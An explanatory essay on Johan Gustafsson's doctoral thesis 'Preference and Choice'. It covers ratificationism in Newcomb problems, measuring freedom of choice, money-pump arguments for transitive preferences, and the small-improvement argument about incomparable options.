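# Johan Gustafsson's "Preference and Choice": transitivity, completeness and money pumps

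## What the thesis contains and the terms it uses

*Preference and Choice* (2011) is Johan E. Gustafsson's doctoral thesis in philosophy, written at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses, and mostly concerns the preferences behind choices. The standard theory of choice under risk assumes that rational preferences are transitive, so a rational person who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, must also like tea at least as much as water. It also assumes that a rational person must be able to rank any two options. Gustafsson defends transitivity by describing how someone whose preferences violate it could end up paying for nothing. He also attacks the leading argument that a rational person may leave some options unranked.

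The thesis grew out of earlier work at the same department. KTH's *Dissertations* page lists Gustafsson's 2009 licentiate thesis, *Essays on value, preference and freedom* (the licentiate is a Swedish research degree below the doctorate). Its abstract describes three essays, which present a framework for preference relations, a critique of an argument about incomparable options, and a measure of freedom of choice. The 2011 doctoral thesis returns to all three subjects and adds an essay on Newcomb problems and another on money pumps. Its introduction is about 58 pages long, roughly the length of the five essays combined.

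All five essays appeared in journals in 2010 or 2011. The bibliography on Philosophie.ch's *Johan E. Gustafsson* page includes Essays I, II and IV. Gustafsson wrote Essay III with Nicolas Espinoza, whose 2006 KTH licentiate thesis dealt with incomparable risks and values.

| Essay | Title | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| I | A Note in Defence of Ratificationism | *Erkenntnis* 75 (2011), 147–150 |
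| II | A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences | *Dialectica* 64 (2010), 251–257 |
| III | Conflicting Reasons in the Small-Improvement Argument | *The Philosophical Quarterly* 60 (2010), 754–763 |
| IV | An Extended Framework for Preference Relations | *Economics and Philosophy* 27 (2011), 101–108 |
| V | Freedom of Choice and Expected Compromise | *Social Choice and Welfare* 35 (2010), 65–79 |

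Gustafsson later taught at the University of York and then accepted a chair at the University of Texas at Austin starting in 2025–26, according to Leiter Reports' *Gustafsson from York to Texas*. Philosophers who cite the thesis itself, rather than the journal versions, tend to work on hard comparisons. PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for the thesis includes Erik Carlson on vagueness and incomparability and Henrik Andersson's Lund dissertation on value comparisons.

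### Newcomb problems and freedom of choice

Unlike the other essays, Essays I and V are not about transitivity or completeness. Essay I addresses a dispute that began when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take Box B alone, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* presents an argument for each choice. One is that people who take only Box B tend to end up rich. The other is that the money is already in Box B or not, so leaving Box A behind just costs you $1,000.

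If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the expected value is $990,000 given that you take only Box B, and $11,000 given that you take both boxes. Evidential decision theorists treat an act as evidence about the state of the world, so they take only Box B. Causal decision theorists count only what an act brings about. They take both boxes, because doing so adds $1,000 whatever the chance that Box B is full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* puts this difference between evidence and causation at the centre of the theory. More generally, a Newcomb problem is a choice in which an act is evidence of something good or bad that it does nothing to cause.

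Ratificationism is meant to improve on both camps. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a ratifiable act as one "that is optimal if chosen". To test an act, you suppose that you have decided on it, treat that decision as evidence, and check whether you would still want to do it. Taking both boxes passes this test, but taking only Box B fails, because once you had decided on it, you would be confident that Box B was full and would get $1,000 more by taking Box A as well.

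Andy Egan had argued that cases of this kind defeat evidential decision theory, causal decision theory and every form of ratificationism. In the Smoking Lesion, which *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* sketches, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and Susan would mildly prefer to smoke. An evidential decision theorist tells her not to, though abstaining would not protect her. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, thinks he is probably not one, and is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press. Causal reasoning favours pressing, which looks mad. The case is also a problem for ratificationists, because neither option is ratifiable. Pressing is evidence that Paul will die, and refraining is evidence that he could safely have pressed. Schwarz says more generally that ratificationist rules often give no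 verdict in just the cases they are meant to handle.

Egan therefore considered a lexical version, on which an agent picks a ratifiable option if there is one and otherwise follows another rule. Neuteboom, in *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?*, follows Anil Gupta in holding that a counterexample refutes this version too. In the Three-Option Smoking Lesion, Susan can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or abstain. Cigar smokers tend to be people who would have been better off with cigarettes, and vice versa, but both groups would have done worse by abstaining. Only abstaining is ratifiable, yet it seems the wrong choice. Gustafsson's four-page reply proposes a new version of ratificationism that gives the intuitively right answer in all three cases. This answers Egan's claim that no ratificationist could do so, though the new version may still fail in other cases. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz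 (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, argues that a minimal ratificationist theory fares better than orthodox causal decision theory when an agent must decide whether to gather free evidence.

Essay V asks how much freedom of choice a set of options offers. The number of options is a poor measure, since ten nearly identical shirts give a shopper little more freedom than one. Gustafsson (2010), in *Freedom of choice and expected compromise*, instead uses the expected compromise, which is the average distance between an alternative drawn at random from everything that could possibly have been on offer and the most similar option actually on offer. The smaller the expected compromise, the more freedom the set offers. Suppose that trains could leave at 8, 9, 17 and 18 o'clock, and that dissimilarity is the number of hours between departures. A timetable with trains at 8 and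 9 has distances of 0, 0, 8 and 9, an average of 4.25 hours. A timetable with trains at 8 and 18 has distances of 0, 1, 1 and 0, an average of half an hour. Both timetables have two trains, but the second gives the traveller far more freedom. A weighted version of the measure also takes into account how valuable the possible options are.

A measure of this sort does not explain why freedom of choice matters. Gustafsson later found a problem with the liberal claim that such freedom is valuable for its own sake as well as for what people get out of it. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2020) lays down five conditions that should hold if the claim is true, and derives a paradox from them.

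### Preferences and how they fit together

For the other three essays, the vocabulary matters more than the cases. Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* (Cambridge University Press) defines that vocabulary using a single relation, "at least as preferred as".

A person strictly prefers X to Y, written P, when X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. A traveller who would always take the window seat over the aisle seat strictly prefers the window seat. Indifference, written I, holds when each option is at least as preferred as the other, as with two fresh cartons of the same milk. A preferential gap, written #, holds when neither option is at least as preferred as the other. In Gustafsson's example, the qualities of an apple and an orange are so different that you cannot compare them, and you neither prefer one nor regard them as equal. Essay III, on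 the small-improvement argument, calls this incomparability.

Indifference and a gap can look the same to an observer, since a person might pick either item in both cases. Gustafsson concedes that the distinction would have no practical weight without some further way to tell them apart. If someone with well-ordered preferences relabelled every tie as a gap, traders could get no more money out of them than before. He therefore looks at what happens when an option gets slightly worse. A souring of an option is a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, while a sweetening is certainly better in one such respect. If two milk cartons are tied, adding five cents to the price of one breaks the tie at once. But if you can't decide between an apple and an orange, a small bruise on the apple may not help you choose. The test is partly a stipulation,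 since Gustafsson counts two options as equal if any souring at all would settle the matter.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as preferred as the other, so that the person either strictly prefers one or is indifferent. A diner who can rank every pair of dishes on a menu, ties included, has complete preferences over that menu. The shopper stuck between apple and orange has incomplete preferences. Essay II assumes completeness without arguing for it, and Gustafsson did not argue for it directly until his 2022 book.

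Transitivity requires that if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z. A commuter who likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as walking, should like the train at least as much as walking. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who violates this requirement. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same, so prefers one lump to two and two to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three and, having a sweet tooth, prefers three to one. Preferences that run in a circle like this are called cyclic. Preferences can also violate transitivity without forming a circle, and Essay II deals with those.

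Completeness and transitivity are also two of the four axioms behind expected utility theory, which concerns prospects, meaning probability distributions over possible outcomes. Together they put all prospects in a single ranking with ties allowed. Independence requires that a preference for X over Y survive when one mixes the same chance of some third prospect into both, and continuity requires that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Given all four, for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, one can assign each outcome *o* a number *u(o)* such that X is at least as preferred as Y exactly when

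Σ p<sub>X</sub>(*o*) · *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ p<sub>Y</sub>(*o*) · *u*(*o*),

where p<sub>X</sub>(*o*) is the probability of *o* under X. In the 2022 book Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence; for continuity he finds only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument".

### The dean and the money pump

The book opens with a story that shows what such an argument looks like. In 1955, a philosopher is offered contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. When the salaries are close, the philosopher chooses by prestige, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But the salaries of A and C are far enough apart that the philosopher chooses by pay, and prefers C to A.

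The dean hints that the candidate could have contract C instead of A for a small payment, and the candidate pays $20. The dean then remarks that B is more prestigious than C and the salary is only a little lower, so the candidate pays another $20 to switch. Next the dean observes that A is more prestigious still, and the candidate pays a third $20. The candidate is now back with contract A, the original offer, but $60 poorer, and the dean suggests C again.

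In every trade, the candidate got something they preferred to what they gave up. The candidate pays because Gustafsson assumes that a person who strictly prefers one thing to another would always give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. The charge of irrationality rests on a further assumption, that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. The dean only has to be possible, because Gustafsson thinks that whether a person is rational should not depend on which situations they happen to face.

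The word "knowingly" is a problem for the story, because the candidate takes each offer as if it were the last. Suppose the candidate knew all three offers in advance, and knew that a refusal would end the bargaining. A candidate holding B would accept the final trade to A, so moving from C to B would lead to A at a total cost of $60. C at a cost of $20 is better, so the candidate buys C, declines the next offer and leaves as an assistant professor on $6,000, having paid once for a contract that was never on offer for free. An agent who predicts later choices and uses those predictions to make earlier ones is using backward induction. To be convincing, a money-pump argument has to work on people who reason this way.

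Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing when rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploitation at every step. A pump is non-forcing when going along is rationally permitted at every step but not required at some step. The dean's scheme is forcing for a candidate who looks at one offer at a time, since the candidate strictly prefers each new contract even after paying the $20.

Preferential gaps easily give rise to non-forcing pumps. Someone swaps an apple for an orange, which seems permissible, since they do not prefer the apple. A trader then offers a slightly bruised apple for the orange. If the gap remains despite the bruise, accepting seems permissible again, and the person ends up with a worse apple than they started with. But they could just as reasonably have kept the orange, and then the trader would have swapped an orange for an apple and gained nothing. Gustafsson grants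 that non-forcing pumps are implausible as schemes for making money. To turn one into an argument against the preferences, he needs a further premise about how a series of choices can be irrational when no single choice in it seems to be.

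## The argument for transitive preferences

The dean can exploit the candidate only because the candidate's strict preferences form a cycle. Preferences can also violate transitivity without such a cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson returns to the coffee drinker, who now cares only about taste. So the drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. If a is the cup with three lumps, b the cup with one and c the cup with two, then aPb, bIc and aIc.

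The dean's scheme does not work on this drinker. It requires someone holding a to pay to swap it for c, and the drinker sees no difference worth paying for. The same is true of anyone with the preferences aPb, bPc and aIc. If preferences are complete, these two patterns and the circle are the only ways three options can violate transitivity. Essay II tries to turn both patterns into circles of strict preference, so that a money pump can work on them too.

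### Bonuses and coloured balls

Other philosophers had already tried this. One proposal gave the agent a small bonus for taking c in place of a. An agent who was indifferent between a and c should then strictly prefer c plus the bonus to a, and the pump still makes money as long as the trader charges more for the other swaps than the bonus costs.

Gustafsson objects that a bonus need not have this effect. Suppose you are indifferent between a trip to Florida and a trip to California. You would rather have the California trip with an extra dollar than without it, but you may still be indifferent between California with the dollar and Florida. Those preferences have the same form as the coffee drinker's. The claim that the dollar must make you prefer California assumes a special case of PI-transitivity (if xPy and yIz, then xPz). Anyone who thinks the coffee drinker is rational already rejects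 PI-transitivity, so the argument begs the question.

George Schumm's 1987 proposal uses no bonuses. His agent considers nine balls, three in each of three colours, and has intransitive preferences like the coffee drinker's within each colour. The balls can be divided into three sets, each with one ball of every colour, so that each set is better than the next in one colour and tied with it in the other two, with the first set following the third. But this requires three separate groups of intransitive preferences, as Mongin (2012) also stresses in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. It would therefore not work against someone whose preferences are intransitive only about sugar.

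### Three lotteries

Gustafsson gets by with a single intransitive triple by using states of the world where Schumm used colours. Take three states, such as the three colours on a roulette wheel, of which exactly one will come up. Each has some positive probability, and the agent's choice has no influence on which it will be. Now offer three lotteries that pay out a, b and c in rotation:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
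|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | a | b | c |
| L2 | b | c | a |
| L3 | c | a | b |

The argument then needs a dominance principle. Under this principle, a rational agent strictly prefers one lottery to another if the first lottery's outcome is at least as preferred in every state and strictly preferred in at least one state with positive probability. The principle applies only when the states are independent of the choice, which excludes Newcomb problems.

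The coffee drinker's preferences over the lotteries now follow state by state:

| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 | aPb | bIc | cIa | L1 P L2 |
| L2 and L3 | bIc | cIa | aPb | L2 P L3 |
| L3 and L1 | cIa | aPb | bIc | L3 P L1 |

The drinker's strict preferences form a circle over lotteries for coffee, though not over cups of coffee. The other pattern, aPb, bPc and aIc, gives the same circle, with a strict preference in two of the three states in each row.

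Suppose each state has a probability of 1/3 and the drinker holds L1. A trader offers L3 for a cent, then L2 for another cent, then L1 for a third. The drinker prefers each new lottery to the old one and ends up with L1 again, three cents poorer. The payments look especially foolish because every lottery gives the same one-in-three chance of each cup. But to treat the three lotteries as equal because their odds are identical, the drinker would have to give up dominance and turn down the chance to do better in one state without doing worse in the others.

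The argument fails if there is a preferential gap between a and c. In each of the three pairs of lotteries, there is a state in which one lottery yields a and the other yields c. With a gap, neither outcome is at least as preferred as the other, so the dominance principle does not apply to any of the pairs. Essay II therefore has to assume completeness.

Dominance is a weaker assumption than PI-transitivity for bonuses, in the sense that the Florida and California trips are not a counterexample to it, but it is still open to some dispute. Mongin points out that everyone accepts a simpler principle, that a lottery is preferred if it is strictly better in every state. Gustafsson needs the stronger version because the coffee drinker's lotteries differ in only one state per comparison. But critics of the stronger version mostly have games between several players in mind, and Mongin grants that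 the lottery argument seems safe from their objections.

Mongin has two objections of his own. One is that Gustafsson cannot simply stipulate that all three states have positive probability, because the relevant probabilities depend on what the agent believes. If the coffee drinker is certain that State 1 will not come up, L1 and L2 tie and the preferences no longer form a cycle. Using a fair roulette wheel doesn't rule this out, since the drinker may not believe that it is fair. This shows that some people with intransitive preferences would avoid the money pump in some situations. The objection is weaker if, as Gustafsson holds, the situation in which the agent is exploited only has to be possible, since the drinker could have had the same tastes and trusted the wheel.

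The other objection is that preferences may depend on the state. Mongin imagines a rock climber who does not know how fit he will be in a year. He will find Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso equally dull if he is in excellent shape, and equally horrendous if he is in mediocre shape. He will care which one he climbs only if his fitness is fair. He will then prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso, which is about 750 metres lower, but will be indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of them. If the three states are the three levels of fitness, he has no strict preferences in two of them. He then has just one strict preference among the lotteries, rather than the three needed for a circle.

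An obvious reply is to let the colour on a roulette wheel, instead of the climber's fitness, decide which mountain each lottery pays. Mongin answers that the states must cover everything the climber is uncertain about. Fitness and colour together make nine states, so "red" lumps together states in which he has different preferences. But the pump also works with all nine states. If the wheel stops on red and his fitness is fair, L1 pays Mont Blanc and L2 pays Gran Paradiso, and he strictly prefers Mont Blanc. In the other eight states he is indifferent between what the two lotteries pay, so L1 dominates L2. The other two comparisons work the same way. Mongin's objection still applies to someone whose tastes change with the wheel itself, like his gambler who is superstitious about colours, but not to the climber.

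### Agents who look ahead

A trader cannot exploit even a full cycle of strict preferences if the agent foresees the trades. Frederic Schick made this objection in 1986, and the candidate who foresees the dean's offers and stops at contract C shows that Schick was right about the standard pump. The lottery argument has the same problem, since its last step applies that pump to the cycle it derives.

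Gustafsson's first answer, in a 2013 article, was to drop the series of trades. Suppose the dean offers all three contracts at once and the candidate must pick one. Whichever the candidate picks, they prefer another, and foresight can't help because there are no later choices. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that preferences between pairs need not settle a choice among three. A person can prefer C to A when those are the only options and still happily choose A when B is also available. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, argues that someone who makes a single choice thereby shows which option they most prefer, so a circle can only appear over several choices. That argument assumes that choices reveal preferences, so it has little force against Gustafsson's later view that a preference is a disposition to rank two options in one's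 mind. Levy's reply is harder to answer, because he accepts that the candidate can have circular preferences and denies only that they determine the three-way choice.

The more successful answer was a better pump, which Rabinowicz (2000) described in *Money Pump with Foresight*. A trader makes up to three offers in total, repeating any that the agent refuses. An agent who accepts all three ends up with A minus a small payment. An agent who refuses once has time for only two of the trades and ends up with B, which is worse. So a far-sighted agent accepts every offer. The weakness is that the agent must expect to choose rationally even after a refusal. If refusing is irrational, someone who has just refused might reasonably doubt that they will choose rationally from then on, and without that confidence the argument fails.

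*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this with the Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent has to pay at the start. In the dean's office example, the candidate holds contract A and knows everything the dean will offer.

1. The candidate can pay $20 to keep A, and there will be no more offers.
2. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B. Accepting ends the matter.
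3. If the candidate refuses again, the dean offers to swap A for C. After that the candidate goes home with whichever contract they hold.

Backward induction starts from the last offer. The candidate prefers C to A and would accept it. The second offer is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and the candidate prefers B. That makes the first offer a choice between A for $20 and B for nothing. The candidate prefers A even at that price, and so pays $20 for a contract they could have had for free by refusing all three offers.

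In this pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the process. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such problems BI-terminating, and their proof avoids the doubtful assumption about what people do after an irrational choice. Suppose that the candidate could rationally refuse both of the first two offers. They would then still be rational at the third and would take C. But they would have known this at the second offer, when they could have had B, so refusing B was irrational. Now suppose that the candidate could rationally refuse just the first offer. They would still be rational at the second and would take B. Knowing that, they should have paid the $20.

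The same three steps work for the coffee drinker, with L1, L2 and L3 in place of the contracts. The agent can also lose far more than $20. If they would always pay one cent more to move from any option to the one they prefer, a long enough chain of offers makes them pay more than $1,000,000 at the start.

Like the dean's original scheme, the argument assumes that paying knowingly for what was free is irrational, that a strict preference is always worth some small payment, and that a person's rationality does not depend on which offers they happen to get. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists three further assumptions:

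- The agent uses backward induction at every choice that they can reach without having acted irrationally.
- Decision-Tree Separability holds: whether an option is rational at a given choice depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach from there.
- The series of offers is possible.

Under Decision-Tree Separability, the candidate cannot refuse C at the third offer on the ground that they had planned to keep A. People who think a rational agent can stick to such a plan reject this principle.

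The assumption that the offers are possible also matters. John Broome's example, which Levy uses too, is a traveller who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and home to Rome. Staying at home seems cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" are different outcomes, the traveller's preferences are not cyclic, and no trader could offer "home instead of Rome" in exchange for mountaineering. A candidate could respond to the dean in the same way, by distinguishing "A for $20" from "A for $20 when I could have had it for nothing" and preferring B to the latter. Gustafsson answers that two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He lets the traveller care about cowardice, but not about the bare fact that some other option was available. Without such a limit,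 nobody could violate transitivity, because a finer description of the outcomes would always remove the violation.

Arif Ahmed has suggested another way out, which he calls self-regulation. When possible, the agent avoids any option that might lead to a result they would not have picked from the full list of results. Someone with circular preferences might pick A, B or C from that list, but not A at a cost of $20, since A for free is better than that and also better than B. So the candidate refuses the dean's first offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof above still shows that refusing is irrational. He also constructs a pump for self-regulators, using the same rotation of outcomes as Essay II. The agent starts with a gamble that gives a one-in-three chance each of A, B and C, and can pay one small fee to keep it. If the agent refuses to pay, then once the result is known they will be offered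 a swap from A to C, from B to A or from C to B for two fees, and will accept it. Refusing therefore also gives a one-in-three chance each of A, B and C, but for two fees instead of one. Both courses cost money, so self-regulation doesn't rule out paying the single fee, which is plainly better.

Some philosophers still treat foresight as a sufficient reply to money pumps. In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) names Sergio Tenenbaum and Johann Frick as examples and explains the Upfront Money Pump again using only one-syllable words.

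The Upfront Money Pump does not work on a short-sighted candidate, who treats each offer as the last. Such a candidate would see no point in paying $20 for a contract they already hold. They would also refuse B, then accept C, and leave without paying anything. The standard pump works on short-sighted people, while the upfront one works on far-sighted people. Gustafsson's later article in *Mind*, "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated", is about a single pump for both groups and for naive agents, who follow whichever plan looks best now without asking whether they will stick to it. Futility Closet's *Express* (2025) reproduces the article's picture of circular preferences, an impossible staircase with three steps, each of which appears higher than the next.

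### Souring and dominance in the 2022 book

By 2022 Gustafsson had two arguments for transitivity. The first one he presents looks much like the proposal he criticised in 2010. This souring approach assumes that if you are indifferent between two options, you will prefer one if the other is made slightly worse.

The coffee drinker example yields cyclic preferences without any lotteries. Suppose the cup with three lumps costs two cents, the cup with two lumps costs one cent, and the cup with one lump is free. The drinker prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three, because the cups in each pair taste the same and the one with less sugar is cheaper. But the drinker prefers three lumps to one, because the sweeter taste is worth two cents. These preferences make the drinker vulnerable to the Upfront Money Pump.

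The travel example is again a problem for the souring assumption. In *Money-Pump Arguments* the trips are to Austin and Boston, and someone indifferent between them may remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson admits that the assumption is a special case of transitivity and so takes for granted part of what he wants to prove. He defends it by arguing that people who remain indifferent despite the dollar charge can be exploited like people with preferential gaps. A trader can use a version of Gustafsson's pump for people with gaps, with indifference in place of the gap.

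This is a better answer than insisting that a dollar must matter, but it makes the souring approach depend on another money pump, the one against gaps, which requires further assumptions. A reader who thinks that pump fails can still treat the traveller as a counterexample.

The dominance argument from Essay II remains in the book as an alternative, under the name "eventwise approach". It uses the same three rotating lotteries, and its great advantage is still that indifferent travellers don't undermine it. But it has a drawback that the souring approach avoids. Gustafsson later uses transitivity to argue for independence, the axiom about mixing the same third prospect into two others, and dominance is close enough to independence that a critic could accuse him of assuming what he is about to prove. He responds by arguing against the best-known counterexamples to dominance without using transitivity.

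To establish only PP-transitivity (if xPy and yPz, then xPz), one can assume less than either approach does. The pattern to exclude is aPb, bPc and aIc. Gustafsson sweetens c slightly, so that it is still worse than b, and assumes only that the sweetened c is not worse than a. Even the traveller can accept that, since an extra dollar doesn't make California worse than Florida. He then adds the sweetened c to a pump in which the agent again pays at the start to keep a. The method doesn't work on the coffee drinker, because someone indifferent between b and c might prefer the sweetened c to b.

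Both main approaches also extend to longer chains, in which each option is at least as preferred as the next, the last is at least as preferred as the first, and at least one of the preferences is strict. The arguments against these chains do not require completeness, so they apply even to people with preferential gaps between other options. However, if someone prefers a to b and b to c but has a gap between a and c, the arguments do not apply, and Gustafsson can call that person irrational only if the gap itself is irrational.

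## Incomparable options and value relations

The traveller who cannot choose between Florida and California, even when California comes with an extra dollar, was a problem for the bonus argument for transitivity. Essay III attacks the small-improvement argument, which starts from the same preferences. That argument's conclusion is that a rational person can have a preferential gap between two options, so rationality does not require completeness.

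In 1954, Leonard Savage suggested slightly improving one of two options between which someone seems indifferent. Ronald de Sousa used this idea in 1974 to argue for incomparability. He described a woman who cannot rank her virtue against $1,000 and still cannot when the sum rises to $1,500. Ruth Chang, who has defended the argument at greatest length, compares a career in law with one in philosophy and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary.

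For the traveller, let F be the Florida trip, C the California trip, and C+ the California trip with an extra dollar. The argument has four premises:

1. The traveller does not prefer C to F, or F to C.
2. The traveller prefers C+ to C.
3. The traveller does not prefer C+ to F.
4. If the traveller prefers C+ to C and is indifferent between C and F, then rationality requires them to prefer C+ to F.

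Premise 4 is PI-transitivity applied to the trips. If the traveller is rational, premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that they are not indifferent between C and F. By premise 1, they don't prefer either trip to the other, so they must have a preferential gap between C and F.

Some versions of the argument seem to do without premise 4. In *Hard Cases of Comparison* (2016), Messerli and Reuter suppose that C and F are equally good and then substitute one for the other. By premise 3, C+ is not better than F, so it would not be better than C either, which contradicts premise 2. But Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that two equally good trips are still different trips, so logic alone doesn't allow replacing one with the other in a comparison with C+. The replacement needs a principle about equal value, and that principle entails PI-transitivity.

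### One set of judgements, two conclusions

Raleigh's main point is that the argument also works in reverse. Suppose that rational preferences must be complete. The traveller prefers neither C nor F, so they must be indifferent between the two. They also prefer C+ to C but do not prefer C+ to F. If these preferences are rational, PI-transitivity is not a requirement of rationality.

The first three premises are therefore compatible with completeness or with PI-transitivity, but not with both. Messerli and Reuter say that people who make such judgements reason intransitively, and their experiments suggest that a significant majority of people do so. Donald Regan argued that a fully rational person would never make these judgements, and would say only that they were uncertain how the options compared.

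Raleigh concludes that the small-improvement argument cannot count against completeness until someone gives an independent reason to trust transitivity more. Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is the more central of the two, but does not think the argument supports that intuition.

### Whether the premises support each other

Essay III instead grants that there may be reasons to believe each premise, but argues that these reasons conflict. For example, a thermometer reading of 30 degrees is a reason to think that the day is hot, and a repairer's note is a reason to think that the thermometer is broken. But the note undermines the reading, so together they give you no reason to believe both that the day is hot and that the thermometer is broken.

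The two main premises of the small-improvement argument are that the traveller's judgements can be rational and that rational preferences obey PI-transitivity. Anyone who defends both premises needs a reason for PI-transitivity that still holds if the traveller is rational. Such a reason is hard to find, as the money pumps for transitivity illustrate. The bonus argument assumes that a dollar would settle the traveller's choice, which premise 3 denies. The argument from three lotteries in Essay II assumes that there are no gaps, but the small-improvement argument is meant to show that there is one.

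Carlson (2011) replies in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* that modifying one of the premises avoids the conflict. One such modification is to require PI-transitivity only among options that a person has fully ranked. Suppose the traveller has no gaps among F, C and C+. They are then indifferent between C and F, and either indifferent between C+ and F or prefer F to C+. Either way, they violate the restricted principle, so a rational traveller must have a gap somewhere among the three trips. This is enough to refute completeness. The lottery argument can support the restricted principle because that argument applies to people without gaps.

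Essay III's objection does not defeat the argument once it is amended in this way. Raleigh doubts that money pumps can favour transitivity over completeness, because the pumps for transitivity assume completeness. But anyone who uses the reverse argument already accepts completeness, so they can grant that assumption. If the traveller is indifferent between F and both versions of the California trip, their preferences have the same form as the coffee drinker's, and the three lotteries can turn them into a cycle. So if the traveller is rational, anyone convinced by the money pump has a reason to give up completeness before transitivity. But the amendment does not show that the traveller is rational, and Gustafsson later argued that gaps can be exploited too.

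A traveller with a gap in their preferences can still choose well by taking any trip to which they prefer no other, which rules out C but allows F or C+. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) show in *Small amendment arguments* that the small-improvement argument is one of three possible arguments from small changes to an option, and they derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. None of these arguments need show that rational choice is impossible. The paper suggests that the arguments may threaten rational choice only if the underlying preferences are complete.

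### When there is no definite answer

Gustafsson also objected in 2013 that the first three premises assume a definite answer to whether the traveller prefers one trip to another, and in hard cases there may not be one. Suppose nothing about the traveller settles exactly how much a day on the beach counts against a day in the mountains. The traveller prefers Florida on some weightings that fit their attitudes, and California on others. An extra dollar changes which trip they prefer only on the few weightings that make the trips almost equal.

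It is then indeterminate whether the traveller prefers C to F, and whether they prefer C+ to F. Premises 1 and 3 rule out these preferences, so neither premise is definitely true. Yet every weighting gives a complete and transitive ranking of the three trips, so the traveller's hesitation is compatible with both completeness and transitivity. The small-improvement argument needs only one hard case with definite answers, but Gustafsson argues that the comparisons its defenders rely on might be indeterminate.

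Chang had already given two arguments against explaining hard cases this way, one based on what such comparisons feel like and the other on the perplexity that remains after them. Gustafsson replies to both. He also rejects an earlier argument by Espinoza, his co-author on Essay III, that the mere possibility of indeterminate values defeats the small-improvement argument.

John Broome had gone further and argued that supposed cases of incomparable value are only cases of indeterminacy. Adding enough money to the California trip would make it clearly better than the Florida trip. If the trips are incomparable at first, and the point at which California becomes better is vague, then at some sum Florida is definitely not better but it is indeterminate whether California is. Broome's collapsing principle implies that California is then better, which contradicts the assumption of indeterminacy.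 True incomparability therefore could not change gradually into betterness.

Gustafsson's counterexample to the collapsing principle involves two cavaliers who differ only in their hair. One is definitely not bald, the other is a borderline case, and a good cavalier must not be bald. The borderline cavalier is definitely not better than the non-bald one, but it is indeterminate whether the non-bald one is better, because it is indeterminate whether the borderline one is bald. The principle wrongly implies that the non-bald cavalier is definitely better. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, defends Broome against the charge that the principle leads to contradictions whenever there are borderline cases, but still finds it implausible. Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, propose a weaker version to avoid such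 counterexamples.

### Keeping and swapping

If people can have attitudes other than preference and indifference, a theory needs a way to describe them. The traditional framework defines preferences by a single hypothetical choice between x and y. Essay IV uses two hypothetical choices, one in which you have x and can swap it for y, and one in which you have y and can swap it for x. *Economics and Philosophy* first published the wrong version of the essay, then reprinted the essay in full with revised notation.

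If you might also be equally willing to keep or swap, there are nine combinations:

| | With y, you would keep it | With y, you would do either | With y, you would swap it for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With x, you would keep it** | Incommensurateness | Mixed | Preference for x |
| **With x, you would do either** | Mixed | Indifference | Mixed |
| **With x, you would swap it for y** | Preference for y | Mixed | Instability |

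A concertgoer who prefers the stalls to the balcony would keep a ticket for the stalls and swap a ticket for the balcony. Someone indifferent between two new ten-dollar notes would be equally willing to keep or swap the one they had. With incommensurateness, a person would keep whichever option they had. An heir might refuse to trade a grandmother's watch for a grandfather's violin, and would also have refused the reverse trade if they had inherited the violin. Instability is the opposite, in that a person would swap whichever option they had. Someone living in the city would move to the country, but once there would want to move back.

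A single choice between the watch and the violin would not reveal the heir's reluctance to trade, because the heir would not yet own either. But a reluctance to trade can have other causes. Someone who is indifferent between two mugs may keep the one they have because swapping is a nuisance, so the hypothetical swaps must involve no such nuisance.

The framework also misses some preferential gaps, as Gustafsson later defined them. A shopper with a gap between an apple and an orange may be willing to swap either for the other, which puts the shopper in the same cell as an indifferent one. Telling the two shoppers apart still requires a soured or sweetened version of one of the fruits.

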